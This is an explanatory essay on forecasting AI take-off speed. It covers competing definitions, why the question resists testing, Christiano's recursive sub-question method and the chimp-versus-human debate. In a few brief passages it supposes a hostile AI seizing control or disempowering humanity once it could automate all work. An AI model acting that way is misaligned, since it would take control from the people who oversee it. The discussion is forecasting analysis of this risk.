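# Reasoning about AI take-off speed through sub-questions answered by intuition

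## Why can't take-off speed simply be tested?

AI take-off is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from limited capability or impact to capability or impact far greater than that of humans. Take-off speed is how long that period lasts. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a take-off fast if it lasted minutes to days, moderate if months or years, and slow if decades or centuries.

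Take-off speed matters because it determines how much time people have to prepare. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) argues that a faster take-off leaves less time to respond to early warnings and to do safety research on systems that resemble the dangerous ones. A faster take-off also raises the chance that one company or state gets a decisive lead.

Forecasters still give very different answers. In November 2026, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* quoted Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, as expecting an "intelligence explosion" in 2027, a period when AI improves itself so quickly that years of progress take months or less. In September 2026, the futurist Ramez Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* estimated that the loop by which AI improves AI would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to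 sustain itself. The same month, Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* described a paper by 22 researchers who thought that the explosion had not begun but that the newest systems were probably getting close to the turning point.

### Several things called take-off speed

Part of the disagreement about take-off speed is over definitions. Barnett started a catalogue of them in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020) because he had asked people who argued for "slow" or "fast" take-off what they meant, and their answers were often quite different from what he had assumed.

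Bostrom defined take-off speed by the time it takes to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at the AI evaluation group METR, objects in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that both endpoints are "slippery". She argues that it is hard to say how far above human level a system has to be to count as superintelligent without saying what it can do in the world.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test in 2018 that avoids the problem by looking only at the economy. Take-off counts as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. World output has lately grown by about 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. If growth climbs to 20%, stays there for four years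 and then jumps to 100%, output has already doubled before the jump (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07), so take-off was slow. If growth stays at 3% until the jump, output rises by less than 13% in the four years before it, so take-off was fast.

"Slow" is an odd word for growth at six times the present rate, and it has caused confusion. Raemon, in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* (2024), argues that it confuses how smooth the change is with how soon it comes. In a smooth take-off, AI starts contributing to AI development early, so the end point may well arrive sooner. He prefers "smooth" and "sharp", and worries that policy makers who hear "slow" will draw the wrong conclusion.

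Davidson's main measure leaves the economy's actual growth aside. In the summary of his report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, he asks how many years will pass between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate 100% of them. Each part of this needs some unpacking:

- A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that a human brain does. A plumber's choice of how to fix a leak counts.
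- Tasks count in proportion to what people earned by doing them in 2020.
- "Readily" means that organisations would profit from adapting their work to the AI, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority.
- "Automate" means that there is enough computing power to run as many copies of the AI as it would take to replace all the people doing the task.

He admits that the starting point is fairly arbitrary. If it were 5%, a single success such as self-driving cars might be enough to reach it, and if it were 50%, AI might already have transformed the world by then. His median estimate was about three years, with a 10% chance of less than four months and a 10% chance of more than twenty years. In a shorter post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he says the worry behind the measure is whether human-level AI will arrive suddenly or after many years of AI that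 is nearly as capable.

These definitions can classify the same events differently. Imagine that AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks in 2030 and all of them in 2033, and superintelligence follows in 2034. Licensing rules and a shortage of factories hold world growth at 4% until the end of 2036, and output doubles in 2037. Take-off lasted three years on Davidson's measure and was moderate on Bostrom's scale. It was fast by Christiano's test, because output grew by only 17% in the four years before 2037. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes how this can happen even without regulation. The part of the economy that AI drives grows quickly from a tiny base and adds little to total output until it is about to dominate.

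Davidson therefore separates capabilities take-off, which concerns what AI can do, from impact take-off, which concerns what it changes. He thinks impact take-off is probably more important and harder to forecast, since regulation and scarce equipment also affect it. Impact can also come all at once after capabilities have grown gradually, for example if rules keep AI out of the economy until a hostile system seizes control.

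Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued for a fast take-off, holds a view of this kind. In comments on Christiano's essay in 2021, he wrote that he mainly expects growth of 5% a year until everybody dies within seconds. At that rate, output takes fourteen years to double, so Christiano's test would find neither a four-year nor a one-year doubling before everybody died.

Cotra suggests another measure, the pace of physical technology such as batteries, materials and spacecraft. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, each calendar year would bring if AI took over all the intellectual work of the scientists in these fields in 2028. On the fast view, AI improves its own software for some months with little effect on the physical world, and then produces centuries' worth of technology in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, the self-improvement loop has to include the machines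 that make the chips, so the change is more gradual but still takes only years. She suspects that most people who doubt the dangers of AI expect no take-off, with research speeding up modestly or not at all.

### Neither proof nor experiment

Even if people agreed on a definition, they would still need a way to find the answer. In *Argument, intuition, and recursion* (2018), Christiano points out that mathematicians settle disputes by formal argument and scientists by experiment, but that neither method works for many questions in policy and futurism. Take-off speed is one of these questions.

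A proof needs premises that everyone accepts. Davidson's calculation divides the distance from 20% to 100% automation by the speed at which developers cover it. He measures the distance by how much more computing power it takes to train the better AI, after allowing for improved algorithms. The logic is valid, but he finds anything from a tenfold to a hundred-millionfold increase plausible for the distance, and rigorous division can't narrow that range.

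Take-off speed can't be tested by experiment because take-off will happen at most once, so nobody can repeat it with a different level of investment or stricter laws to see what changes. Researchers also can't speed it up to get data sooner. As Christiano puts it, "we only get to see one year of the future per year".

When forecasters cannot repeat an event, they usually look for past events of the same kind, which they call a reference class. Kokotajlo tried this with the history of world output in an earlier study for the research group AI Impacts. He checked whether output had ever doubled in some number of years without first having doubled within a period four times as long. He found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled within 4,000 years, and it probably did something similar between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning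 of agriculture. The records for the older case are sparse. Davidson used another data set to compare each doubling time with the one before it. Each of the five doublings since 1913 took more than half as long as the previous one, and each of the four before that, going back to 1100, took between a third and a half as long.

A forecaster who thinks of AI as one more industrial technology will conclude from these figures that output speeds up in stages, and will expect a slow take-off. One who compares AI with farming has a precedent for a more abrupt take-off. Others leave economic history aside and compare AI with the arrival of human beings, who do things that chimpanzees cannot. The figures don't show which comparison is right, because that depends on what advanced AI will be like, which is much of what the forecaster was trying to find out.

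Waiting would settle some of this, but too late to be of much use to anyone who has to prepare. Noah Smith, introducing Naam's essay on his blog, calls himself agnostic and says that we will have to wait and see, which is reasonable for someone who only has to watch. Christiano's test would confirm a slow take-off only after four years of extraordinary growth, and a fast one only after the world economy had doubled in a year. Davidson warns that economic signs may appear long after dangerous capabilities do. His own measure tracks capabilities more closely, but he concedes that nobody has a straightforward way to apply it yet. He also believes that by the time AI could automate everything, it could very likely disempower humanity for good if it wanted to, so anyone who waited for the final measurement would learn the length of take-off at about the time it became too late to prepare.

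Forecasts of a national election can be tested because the date is fixed, everyone agrees on what counts as winning, and there are polls and earlier elections to learn from. A forecaster who gave the loser a 90% chance finds out that night and can look for the mistake before the next vote. Nuño Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023), argues that long-range questions allow very few of these rounds of predicting, checking and improving. He also doubts that skill at short-range questions carries over to long-range ones. For example, "things will change more slowly than you think" is a good rule for next month but may be a bad one for the next twenty years.

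Sempere gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year, or once in fifty years on average. One forecaster says 2% every year and another says 0%. Forecasters are usually compared by Brier score, the squared gap between a probability forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over questions, so that lower is better. After forty-nine years without the catastrophe, the forecaster who says 0% has a perfect score of 0, while the other has 0.0004. If the catastrophe happens in the fiftieth year, their scores become 0.0200 and 0.0196. The forecaster who had the risk right has the worse score for forty-nine years, and only a slightly better one after the fiftieth. Similarly, years in which AI has not taken off can give a forecaster who underestimates the chance of take-off a better score than one who estimates it correctly.

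There is little evidence on the accuracy of long-range forecasts, and it is somewhat mixed. Sempere quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock as saying that in his early research, experts' accuracy fell toward chance about five years out. Sempere contrasts this with a 2023 study in which experts forecast "slow-motion variables" in world politics 25 years ahead and got a Brier score of 0.07, where answering 50% to everything would get 0.25. But "no change" is often a good guess for slow-moving variables, so this result is probably weak evidence about whether experts can forecast how abrupt AI take-off would be.

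### A question with branches

One response is to break the question up, answer most of the pieces by judgement and work through only a few of them in detail, which is the method Christiano describes. The question a forecaster wants answered is the root question, here how fast take-off will be. A sub-question is a narrower question whose answer bears on the one above it. A small tree of sub-questions might look like this:

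- **Root question:** How fast will take-off be?
  - How much useful work will AI do while it is still clearly worse than people?
  - How strongly will AI speed up the research that produces better AI?
  - How long will regulation and the building of factories hold back the use of new AI?
  - How much should we infer from the difference between chimps and humans?
    - Was evolution selecting for the traits that changed so abruptly between them?

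Depth is the number of steps from a sub-question up to the root. The question about evolution has depth two, and the other four have depth one.

The forecaster first answers all four sub-questions by intuition, without working through an argument. Someone might feel that mediocre AI will already do a great deal of paid work, which favours a slow take-off in Christiano's sense because output would have time to double before the best systems arrive. Expanding a sub-question means replacing the intuitive answer with an argument, which raises sub-questions of its own. Christiano added the question about evolution to the tree this way, when he looked harder at the comparison with chimps. He first answers that question by intuition too, and may or may not expand it later.

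The sub-questions that belong in the tree depend on the definition of take-off. The question about regulation and factories matters a lot for Christiano's test, since delays can hold output down for years and then release it all at once. It matters much less for Davidson's measure, because he asks what AI could readily automate, whether or not anyone allows it. Two people who both say "three years" may have been answering different root questions, and they can quickly find out by comparing their sub-questions.

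Some of the sub-questions are easier to test than the main question. AI research is speeding up now, inside companies that could measure the change. Mother Jones describes an attempt in which four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and concluded in November 2026 that development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly thanks to AI. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders who want to use that figure to answer their own sub-questions have to decide how far to trust it, mostly by intuition too.

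## How does the method work, step by step?

Christiano introduces the method in *Argument, intuition, and recursion* with the example of an economist who wants to know how a tariff on steel would affect employment. The economist starts with a model from a first-year course, in which buyers and sellers respond to prices, and wages adjust until everyone who wants a job at the going wage has one. In this model, the tariff moves workers into steelmaking and out of industries that use steel, such as car-making, and total employment hardly changes.

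After calculating the results of enough simple models, the economist can guess the result of the next one in seconds. The guess is a useful approximation of the calculation. But Christiano thinks it is worse than a guess trained on the real world, and that an economist who could watch thousands of actual tariffs and taxes should learn from those instead.

The speed lets the economist take on harder questions. The simple model leaves out the time laid-off car workers need to find new jobs, the tariffs other countries might impose in return, and the lack of competition among steel companies. Working out each of these properly would take a new model. The economist can instead guess how much each would change the answer, and work out only the ones that seem to matter. After doing this for many policies, the economist gets good at guessing which assumptions a simple model's conclusion depends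 on. This helps the economist build better models and design better experiments, whose results the economist can also practise predicting.

Each round of practice relies on quick judgements learned in the round before, so the full explanation behind a judgement grows geometrically, Christiano says. If a question in each round takes ten such judgements, answering a third-round question in full would take a thousand first-year calculations. He also says the process can't reveal anything that wasn't already implicit in the first-year assumptions. If those assumptions are wrong about how employers set wages, the economist's intuitions will be too, unless data from real labour markets corrects them.

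### From tariffs to take-off

Take-off forecasters can use the same method, though they have much less data to correct them. They answer the sub-questions by intuition, expand a few of them, and then combine the answers into a new view of the root question. They repeat this for as long as it seems worthwhile.

One sub-question is how long regulation and factory construction will delay the use of new AI. A forecaster might first guess ten years. She then expands the question by asking how much of the economy needs a licence to use AI, whether companies could move the work to countries with looser rules, and how long it takes to build a chip factory. She answers these by intuition too, and together her answers suggest about four years. With a shorter delay, output stays flat for less time while capabilities grow, so she moves a little towards a slow take-off in Christiano's sense. She could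 now expand the question about chip factories, or leave her answer as a guess and move on.

The economist started with simple techniques and worked up to bigger questions, while the forecaster breaks down a big question to find out which small ones matter. Christiano thinks combining the two usually makes the most sense. For example, a forecaster who keeps running into sub-questions about how quickly industries adopt new machines might do well to set take-off aside for a week and study how tractors and electric motors spread. Questions about tractors and motors may never appear in the tree, but practice on them can improve the forecaster's guesses about the sub-questions that do.

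### The two updates

Once the forecaster has reached an answer by argument, she updates her belief about that question to match, for example from ten years to four. If the new answer differs from her original guess, she also corrects the intuition that produced it.

The second change takes more thought, because she has to work out why her guess was wrong. Perhaps she guessed ten years because she was thinking of medicine and aviation, which are among the most heavily regulated industries. If so, she has probably overestimated other delays for the same reason, such as how long banks will take to let AI approve loans. She should lower those guesses too, even though she hasn't looked at any argument about banks.

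Christiano says that a naive account of reasoning includes only the first update, but he thinks the second is where "99% of the important stuff happens". The figure isn't a measurement, but there is a good reason for it. A forecaster with sixty sub-questions who expands three of them still answers fifty-seven by intuition. The first update improves three answers, while the second can improve many of the other fifty-seven, as well as answers to questions she hasn't considered yet.

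Applying a lesson to other estimates can also make them worse. If she lowers all her estimates of delay, for example, she may lower one about new power stations that was already right. She has to judge by intuition how far a lesson carries over.

The two updates differ only in degree, since a remembered answer to one exact question is a very narrow intuition. Christiano says he has no use for a stored answer to "how fast will AI take-off be?". He has a cluster of intuitions that he can use to answer a hundred variants of the question, which is useful because people define take-off in so many ways. Someone who has only memorised "three years" can't say how that estimate changes if the starting point moves from 20% of tasks to 5%.

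He describes several kinds of intuition that the second update can train:

- **How much weight to give each source of opinion.** A snap judgement, an analogy and a colleague's view may all point different ways. Christiano sets the weights partly by how well each source has predicted real events, but largely by how well it has predicted the conclusions he reached after more argument. He leans heavily on two people he knows for this reason.
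- **Rules of thumb.** He often uses a group of "anti-fanaticism" heuristics, which tell him not to let one consideration count for unboundedly more than another. He can't state the rule simply or give a general argument for it, but he has a sense of when it applies.
- **Unconscious judgements.** These are easiest to see in mathematics, where practice has given him a feel for certain tools that lets him answer hard questions quickly. He thinks that something similar happens with questions about the economics of a fast take-off, but that intuitions there are harder to see and less reliable.

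### The procedure as an algorithm

The procedure is recursive, which means that one of its steps is to carry out the whole procedure again on a smaller question. It needs a rule for when to stop, and a counter provides one. The counter is the number of further levels that the forecaster will allow herself to open beneath a question. To answer a question with the counter at *n*:

1. Write down an intuitive answer.
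2. If the counter is zero, use that answer and stop.
3. Otherwise, list the sub-questions whose answers bear on the question.
4. Answer each of them by this same procedure. Set the counter to *n* − 1 for the few that seem worth expanding and to zero for the rest.
5. Combine the answers into a new answer to the question, and adopt it as the current belief.
6. If it differs from the intuitive answer, work out why and correct the intuition.

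The forecaster starts with the root question and a small counter. Later she can repeat the process with better intuitions and perhaps a larger counter. Writing down the guess first is worthwhile because people who have just worked through an argument easily convince themselves that they expected its conclusion.

Ought's *Recursive amplification*, a tutorial for programmers, implements much of this as a short program that puts questions to a language model. A counter sets how many levels of sub-questions the program uses. At zero, the model answers the question directly. At one, the model lists sub-questions and answers them, and the program then asks it the original question with those answers as background. At two, the sub-questions get sub-questions of their own. The model combines the answers by judgement rather than by a formula, as a forecaster does at step 5 unless she has built a numerical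 model.

The program leaves out the last step, so the model doesn't improve from one question to the next. It also expands every sub-question to the same level, which a person would rarely have time to do. If each question has four sub-questions, a tree five levels deep contains 1,365 questions, and one ten levels deep contains about 1.4 million. A forecaster who expands only one question at each level reaches the fifth level with 21 questions. One of Ought's exercises is to let the model choose whether to answer a question or generate more sub-questions, which is closer to Christiano's method.

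The counter also stops circular arguments from going on forever. Suppose a forecaster thinks that take-off is more likely to be fast if investors are late to put money into AI, because they will have a lot left to spend once AI proves valuable. She also thinks that investors are more likely to be late if take-off is going to be fast, because there will be few useful early systems for them to notice. Each answer depends on the other. If the counter starts at three, she asks about take-off, then investors, then take-off again, and when she returns to investors the counter is at zero and she has to guess.

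Suppose she gives a fast take-off a 60% chance if investors are late and 20% if they aren't. She also gives late investment a 60% chance if take-off will be fast and 20% if it won't. If she guesses at the bottom level that investors have a 50% chance of being late, then the chance of a fast take-off one level up is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%. The same calculation gives a 36% chance of late investment at the next level and about a 34% chance of a fast take-off at the top. Starting with a guess of 90% would have given 37% at the top, so her starting guess hardly matters when the links between the two claims are this weak.

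If each claim guaranteed the other, the argument would add nothing to the guess. Any probability guessed for the bottom claim, whether 50% or 90%, would also be the probability of the top claim.

Christiano suggests the counter for arguments between two people, where a judge supplies the intuition at the bottom. He doubts that people usually need it, because a listener who knows what a speaker is trying to prove will notice if the speaker assumes it. Someone thinking alone has no such listener. He also points out that the counter matches how intuition develops, since an answer with the counter at zero is like a first, untrained guess, and each higher setting is like a later round of practice.

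### What a trained intuition is worth

An intuition trained on arguments is not independent evidence. Christiano says that exploring the arguments fully enough would "screen off" the intuition, meaning that someone who had done so would learn nothing more from it. For example, someone who guesses that a restaurant bill is about $60 and then correctly adds it up to $57 has no reason to move the total back towards $60.

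Christiano says that going through all the arguments is hard in practice and may often take more computation than anyone could manage. A forecaster who has worked through part of an argument can therefore reasonably keep giving her intuitive guess some weight, because it may reflect considerations missing from the argument. But she shouldn't count the same reason twice. If she has spent years on arguments for a slow take-off and now feels that it will be slow, that feeling is mostly a summary of those arguments and can't confirm them.

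When an intuition also draws on experience of the world, that experience is evidence. There is little such evidence about take-off, and Christiano sees argument as a way to learn more from the limited data by working out more of its consequences.

He presents the method partly as a description of how he thinks and partly as a view of how people should think. He says it has helped clarify his own thinking, but he can't offer much empirical evidence that it works well, and he asks readers to take it with a grain of salt. Even if the method were excellent, he thinks demonstrating this would be "a massive scientific project".

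A forecaster could run a smaller test fairly easily by writing down her guess before expanding each sub-question and checking whether her guesses get closer over time to the answers she reaches by argument. This would show whether she was learning to predict her own arguments, but not whether those arguments were right, which is what someone who has to prepare for take-off wants to know.

Christiano thinks people should work through more arguments than they would without the method, since each one improves their intuitions as well as the answer. He also recommends learning from big steps, such as spending a month on the question and going down several levels before comparing the answer with the original intuition. If the forecaster goes down only one level and guesses everything beneath it, her answer comes mostly from the same intuition she is comparing it with.

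### Marking the steps taken on faith

After a few rounds, a forecaster's view mixes things she has worked through with things she has guessed, and it is easy to forget which are which. Shlegeris (2020), in *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models*, suggests a way to keep track, drawing on proof assistants, which are programs that check mathematical proofs. Mathematicians often want to know whether a proof's overall structure works before they fill in the details. In the proof assistant Lean, they can write "sorry" in place of a missing step, and the program will treat that step as proved and check the rest.

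A proof of something complicated might begin as a single "sorry". The mathematician breaks it into three steps, writes "sorry" for each, and keeps breaking these up until real proofs have replaced them all. Shlegeris thinks people should treat questions such as whether to work on AI safety in much the same way, by writing out the structure of the argument and knowing where the "sorrys" are. One of them might be "I believe this because Nick Bostrom says so". He sees nothing wrong with continuing to believe something for that reason, but people who have written it down know better what could change their minds.

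He learned this from a mistake of his own. When he first heard about AI safety, a short argument convinced him that superintelligence would be a big deal, that nobody knew what goal to give it, and that working on the problem might therefore be valuable. Ten years later he still agreed, but he could see several assumptions he hadn't noticed. One was about take-off. If AI becomes more powerful gradually, there will be systems as capable as dozens of people before there are any as capable as all of humanity, and it is less clear that the result would be extinction. He thinks there is a good answer to this objection, but he didn't know he needed one when he first heard the argument.

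Christiano's account describes how to improve guesses, and Shlegeris adds a habit of labelling them. The labels matter most when a guess is several levels down in an argument. Lean's *Axioms*, a chapter of the program's reference manual, explains that "sorry" relies on an assumption that can prove anything, so it should not appear in a finished proof. A theorem can look complete and still depend on a "sorry" in something it cites, so Lean has a command that lists every assumption behind a proof, including those inherited from other proofs. Similarly, a forecaster's careful argument for a three-year take-off may depend on a colleague's estimate, which in turn depends on somebody's hunch.

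Mathematicians also use placeholders to decide what to do next. Dillies (2024) had nearly proved a big theorem in a project still full of small "sorrys". In *Tracking axioms*, Dillies asked other Lean users how to find out which of them the theorem used, in order to deal with those first. Kevin Buzzard suggested replacing a "sorry" with a new named assumption and checking whether the proof relied on it. A forecaster can try something similar by changing one of her guesses and seeing whether her answer to the root question changes.

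The comparison has limits. A mathematician can finish a proof by replacing the last "sorry", but a forecaster who expands a guess usually gets several new guesses. Those guesses can be anything from wild to nearly certain, whereas a "sorry" is either there or not. A proof also fails if one step fails, but Shlegeris thinks that for real-world questions it is often better to weigh many separate arguments than to attempt one complete calculation. He often changes his mind about whether a particular argument is good, while his larger beliefs shift more gradually.

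### Opening the boxes one at a time

Nanda (2022), in *Concrete Advice for Forming Inside Views on AI Safety*, calls a very similar method "zooming in". An inside view is one that someone holds because they understand the arguments for it, rather than because they trust the people who hold it. Nanda, who studies how neural networks work internally, starts with a confusing claim and treats it as a black box. He then opens it to find several smaller black boxes. His example is the claim that it is valuable to work on reducing existential risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), and he breaks it into four parts:

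- AGI will probably arrive within fifty years.
- By default, it will probably want to do something catastrophic.
- If it wants to, it will probably succeed.
- People can do things today that make this less likely.

Each of these is easier to think about than the original claim, though none settles it. Nanda likes the method because there is always an obvious next step and a rough measure of progress. He suggests setting a timer for five minutes and seeing how far one gets. A box that remains confusing should stay in the tree as a black box rather than be treated as understood.

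He also recommends separating understanding someone else's tree, which includes temporarily accepting its assumptions, from deciding whether to believe it. He thinks people who try to do both at once tend to agree with whatever sounds obvious and reject whatever sounds strange. Christiano's method doesn't include this separation, which would probably help a forecaster who already has strong intuitions about take-off.

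In a comment on the post, Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubts that zooming in is a good way to build a view from scratch. He thinks the hard part is finding the right sub-claims, and that a beginner's first and second levels will be bad and change over time. He and Shlegeris differ even in how they divide up the question of why to work on AI safety. But he finds the method useful for extending an already fairly well-developed view. He expects the upper levels of his own tree to stay mostly the same for years, so the questions at the bottom are probably worth investigating.

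This is a problem for Christiano's procedure too, because listing the sub-questions at step 3 takes as much intuition as answering them. A forecaster who never thinks to ask about chip factories won't notice the omission by improving her other answers, but she may notice it if she occasionally redraws the tree from scratch or looks at someone else's.

Nanda's most important addition is a warning that inside views "tend to feel true a lot more than they are true". His own just seem to him to be how the world is. But many people find their inside views compelling even though those views contradict each other, so most must be wrong somewhere. He also thinks nobody could form a view on when AGI will arrive without trusting other people for some of it, since the question involves economics, computer hardware, international relations and much else. As crude alternatives, he suggests going with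 the majority among five respected researchers, or picking one of the five at random and adopting all of that person's beliefs. He predicts that either would be closer to the truth than the vast majority of inside views, though he gives no data.

Christiano's second update may add to this feeling of truth. A forecaster who keeps correcting her intuitions to match her arguments will find that they agree more and more often, and she will feel surer of both, even if the arguments share a mistake. Asking other people helps only if they don't make the same mistake. Since Christiano decides whom to trust largely by who predicts the conclusions he reaches after more argument, someone who shares his mistake could seem especially trustworthy.

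## What does one chain look like, from chimps and humans to take-off speed?

One sub-question about take-off speed is how much to infer from the difference between chimps and humans. People who disagree about take-off have argued over it for years. They weren't deliberately following Christiano's procedure, but their argument has the same shape, because each writer took a step that someone else had settled quickly and opened it up. It goes down four levels:

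1. How much does the gap between chimps and humans tell us about AI?
2. Was evolution selecting for the abilities that make humans powerful?
3. Would simple changes have made chimps much better at accumulating culture?
4. Will AI developers overlook changes that are just as simple?

The questions about culture and developers are both direct sub-questions of the one about evolution. But whether developers will repeat evolution's oversight matters only if evolution overlooked something, so it makes sense to ask about culture first.

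### How much can chimps tell us?

Humans and chimps had a common ancestor a few million years ago, which is recent by the standards of evolution, and their brains are still similar. Yet only humans have built cities and gone to the moon. Someone who thinks AI development will follow the same pattern will expect AI to be fairly unimpressive for a long time and then become extremely powerful with little warning. That would be a fast take-off by Christiano's test.

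If the comparison is a poor guide, the forecaster loses an argument for a fast take-off without gaining one for a slow take-off. She then has to rely on her other sub-questions, such as how much useful work mediocre AI will do.

Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the comparison online in September 2021, after Yudkowsky wrote a long response to Christiano's essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018), where Christiano proposed his test. Yudkowsky wrote that chimps have at least 95% of the "brain tech" of humans but less than 10% of the impact on the environment. Neither number was measured, but few people would dispute the mismatch.

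He concludes that some fairly small change to a chimp-like brain must bring most human abilities at once, because humans gained so many so quickly and natural selection adds only a few genes at a time. Human ancestors needed brains for chipping hand axes and outwitting each other, and the same brains could also design nuclear plants. AI developers could come across a similarly small change.

"Quickly" is much harder to define for AI. If the chimp and human lines split seven million years ago, the time since then is about 0.2% of the four billion years of life on Earth. The same share of seventy years of AI research would be about six weeks. If we count from the first animals, around 600 million years ago, the equivalent is about ten months. Nobody knows which starting point is right, or whether either is, so the forecaster has to rely on intuition.

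Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, gives the comparison no weight. A "sharp left turn" is a sudden, broad jump in what AI can do. He rejects the argument that, just as evolution built human minds that improve much faster than evolution does, training could create something inside an AI that improves much faster than training does.

One reason to doubt the parallel is that most of what an animal learns dies with it, since evolution passes on only genes. Once humans could pass on a lot of knowledge, progress sped up enormously. AI developers can already copy everything a model has learned, so they may have no similar bottleneck to remove. However, chimps also learn things from each other that they need to survive, so the bottleneck was only ever partial.

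### Was evolution selecting for what makes humans powerful?

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano mostly answers no. He writes that "chimps are nearly useless because they aren't optimized to be useful". Evolution favours traits that help an animal leave descendants in its current environment, and for chimps those traits had little to do with technology, science or culture.

He gives two reasons why evolution might not develop abilities that later turn out to be so valuable. Evolution doesn't select for skills that will matter only to an animal's distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, while much of the benefit of human intelligence goes to groups. Someone who teaches the next generation, for example, gains little from it. So these abilities could stay undeveloped for a long time and then improve very fast once circumstances made them useful.

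If evolution had been selecting for technology all along but made no progress until humans appeared, that would suggest that steady effort can produce a sudden result. If it hadn't, the jump may only show that selection for technology started late. Christiano expects AI companies to aim for usefulness the whole time, so he expects usefulness to rise more steadily. He also notes that humans' lead over chimps is much smaller at the things chimps evolved to do.

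This removes a reason to doubt a slow take-off, but it doesn't show that take-off will be slow. Christiano bases that claim on a general expectation that a slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the thing itself. If many people are trying to make it, someone will probably make the worse version first. Somewhat worse AI would therefore be changing the economy before the best AI arrived.

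Yudkowsky calls this an argument from ignorance. As he sees it, Christiano shows that evolution differs from AI development and then goes back to assuming smooth progress without defending it. Yudkowsky thinks the human case is still evidence about which designs are possible, whatever evolution was selecting for.

Yudkowsky also argues that a small improvement in a design can greatly increase its effects. In a nuclear reactor, each generation of neutrons produces the next, and the multiplication factor is the size of one generation divided by the size of the one before. After 10,000 generations, a factor of 0.999 shrinks the number of neutrons to about 1/22,000 of its starting value, while a factor of 1.001 multiplies it by about 22,000. He thinks AI that improves AI could behave like this, with one version having little effect and a slightly better one setting off an intelligence explosion.

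His other examples include the Wright brothers' aeroplane and Bitcoin, which had no predecessor with 95% of the ideas and 10% of the transactions. These show that jumps happen, but he picked them because they were jumps, so they are little evidence of how common jumps are. He also accepts that AI's general ability should grow along a somewhat different curve if people are aiming for it. So he and Christiano largely agree that evolution wasn't aiming at usefulness, but they disagree about what to expect when people are aiming at it.

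The shared premise can support opposite conclusions. Christiano has suggested that a mind only as clever as a crow, but designed for science, might do science better than humans. Fairly limited AI could then be very useful, which favours a slow take-off. But a colleague of Yudkowsky's recalled hearing him use the same premise to explain why he expected a fast one, presumably because people who try seriously might quickly find a lot that evolution missed.

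*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, a reply to Christiano's essay, argues that evolution is still weak evidence for a jump. It describes possible minds as points on a landscape, with height representing intelligence. Evolution moves across this landscape in small steps, so if intelligence rose abruptly, there must be cliffs. A process that optimizes directly for intelligence follows the steepest way up, so it may be more likely to reach a cliff.

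A reader objected in a comment that evolution may only have started selecting for intelligence late and then climbed an ordinary slope, in which case the human example is little evidence either way. Nobody knows the shape of the landscape well enough to choose between these accounts. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* concludes that forecasters have to rely almost entirely on their own understanding of intelligence.

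### Could chimps easily have had more culture?

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo (2020) called Christiano's reply the "changing selection pressures argument" and broke it into two narrower questions. One was whether simple changes to chimps or other animals would have made them much better at accumulating culture. Ngo gave this a 50% probability.

If the answer is yes, the human jump happened because evolution had not been selecting for the abilities behind it, and developers who aim for useful AI may avoid a similar jump. If the answer is no, culture may become possible or worthwhile only when other abilities are nearly in place. In that case, AI could jump as well, even if developers make no mistakes.

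Ngo thinks chimps already have good general abilities, such as memory, and good social abilities, such as reading each other's emotions. They lack cultural abilities such as language, imitation and teaching. The shape of the mouth and throat can't be the whole explanation, because parrots can form words and have no language either. He considers three explanations, with a rough probability that each is the most important:

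- Advanced culture isn't very useful to a species without near-human abilities of other kinds (40%).
- It would be useful, but evolution doesn't directly select for it in such species (45%).
- It is too complex for them to acquire (15%).

Part of the evidence for the view that culture isn't useful enough comes from work by Lewis and Laland on how skills spread. Suppose each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*. On average, 1/(1 − *p*) people will try to learn it, counting the first who fails. That is 10 if *p* is 90%, 20 if 95% and 100 if 99%. A small improvement in copying could therefore let a species build up far more knowledge. Ngo also mentions Dunbar's theory that human brains grew to cope with larger groups, in which culture may be more useful.

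A commenter objected that some skills, such as catching a fish, are easier to copy than others, such as building a house. As a species got better at copying, it might therefore acquire skills one after another, without any jump in the total. Ngo agreed that his argument wasn't conclusive and said it pointed to an intuition, which the simulations in the paper supported.

Culture is hard to select for because a speaker gains nothing without a listener, and a listener has to worry about lies. Yet animals have evolved many kinds of altruism despite similar problems, often starting with relatives. Ngo finds it hard to see why culture didn't start this way too if it would have been so useful. He still gives this explanation 45%, his largest probability, mainly because of a thought experiment. When he imagines people breeding chimps for a few thousand years, which nobody has tried, it seems quite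 plausible to him that the chimps would acquire useful culture.

He finds complexity the hardest to judge. Human infants' ability to learn language looks very sophisticated, but nobody knows how much evolution had to add specifically for it. If it builds on other abilities, then AI might also gain important skills quickly once it has the ones they depend on.

Ngo assigns 55% to explanations that make a jump in AI more likely and 45% to the one that fits Christiano's view. He calls these probabilities very rough. The forecaster now has a much more specific question, with some research relevant to it, but is still close to even odds.

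Readers then disagreed about which answer supported which side. One thought a no supported Yudkowsky, because culture would then depend on a real threshold. Another thought a yes supported Yudkowsky, because if a simple change transforms chimps, a simple change might transform AI. The first reader admitted to being confused. Rohin Shah said there must have been simple changes, or humans wouldn't have evolved.

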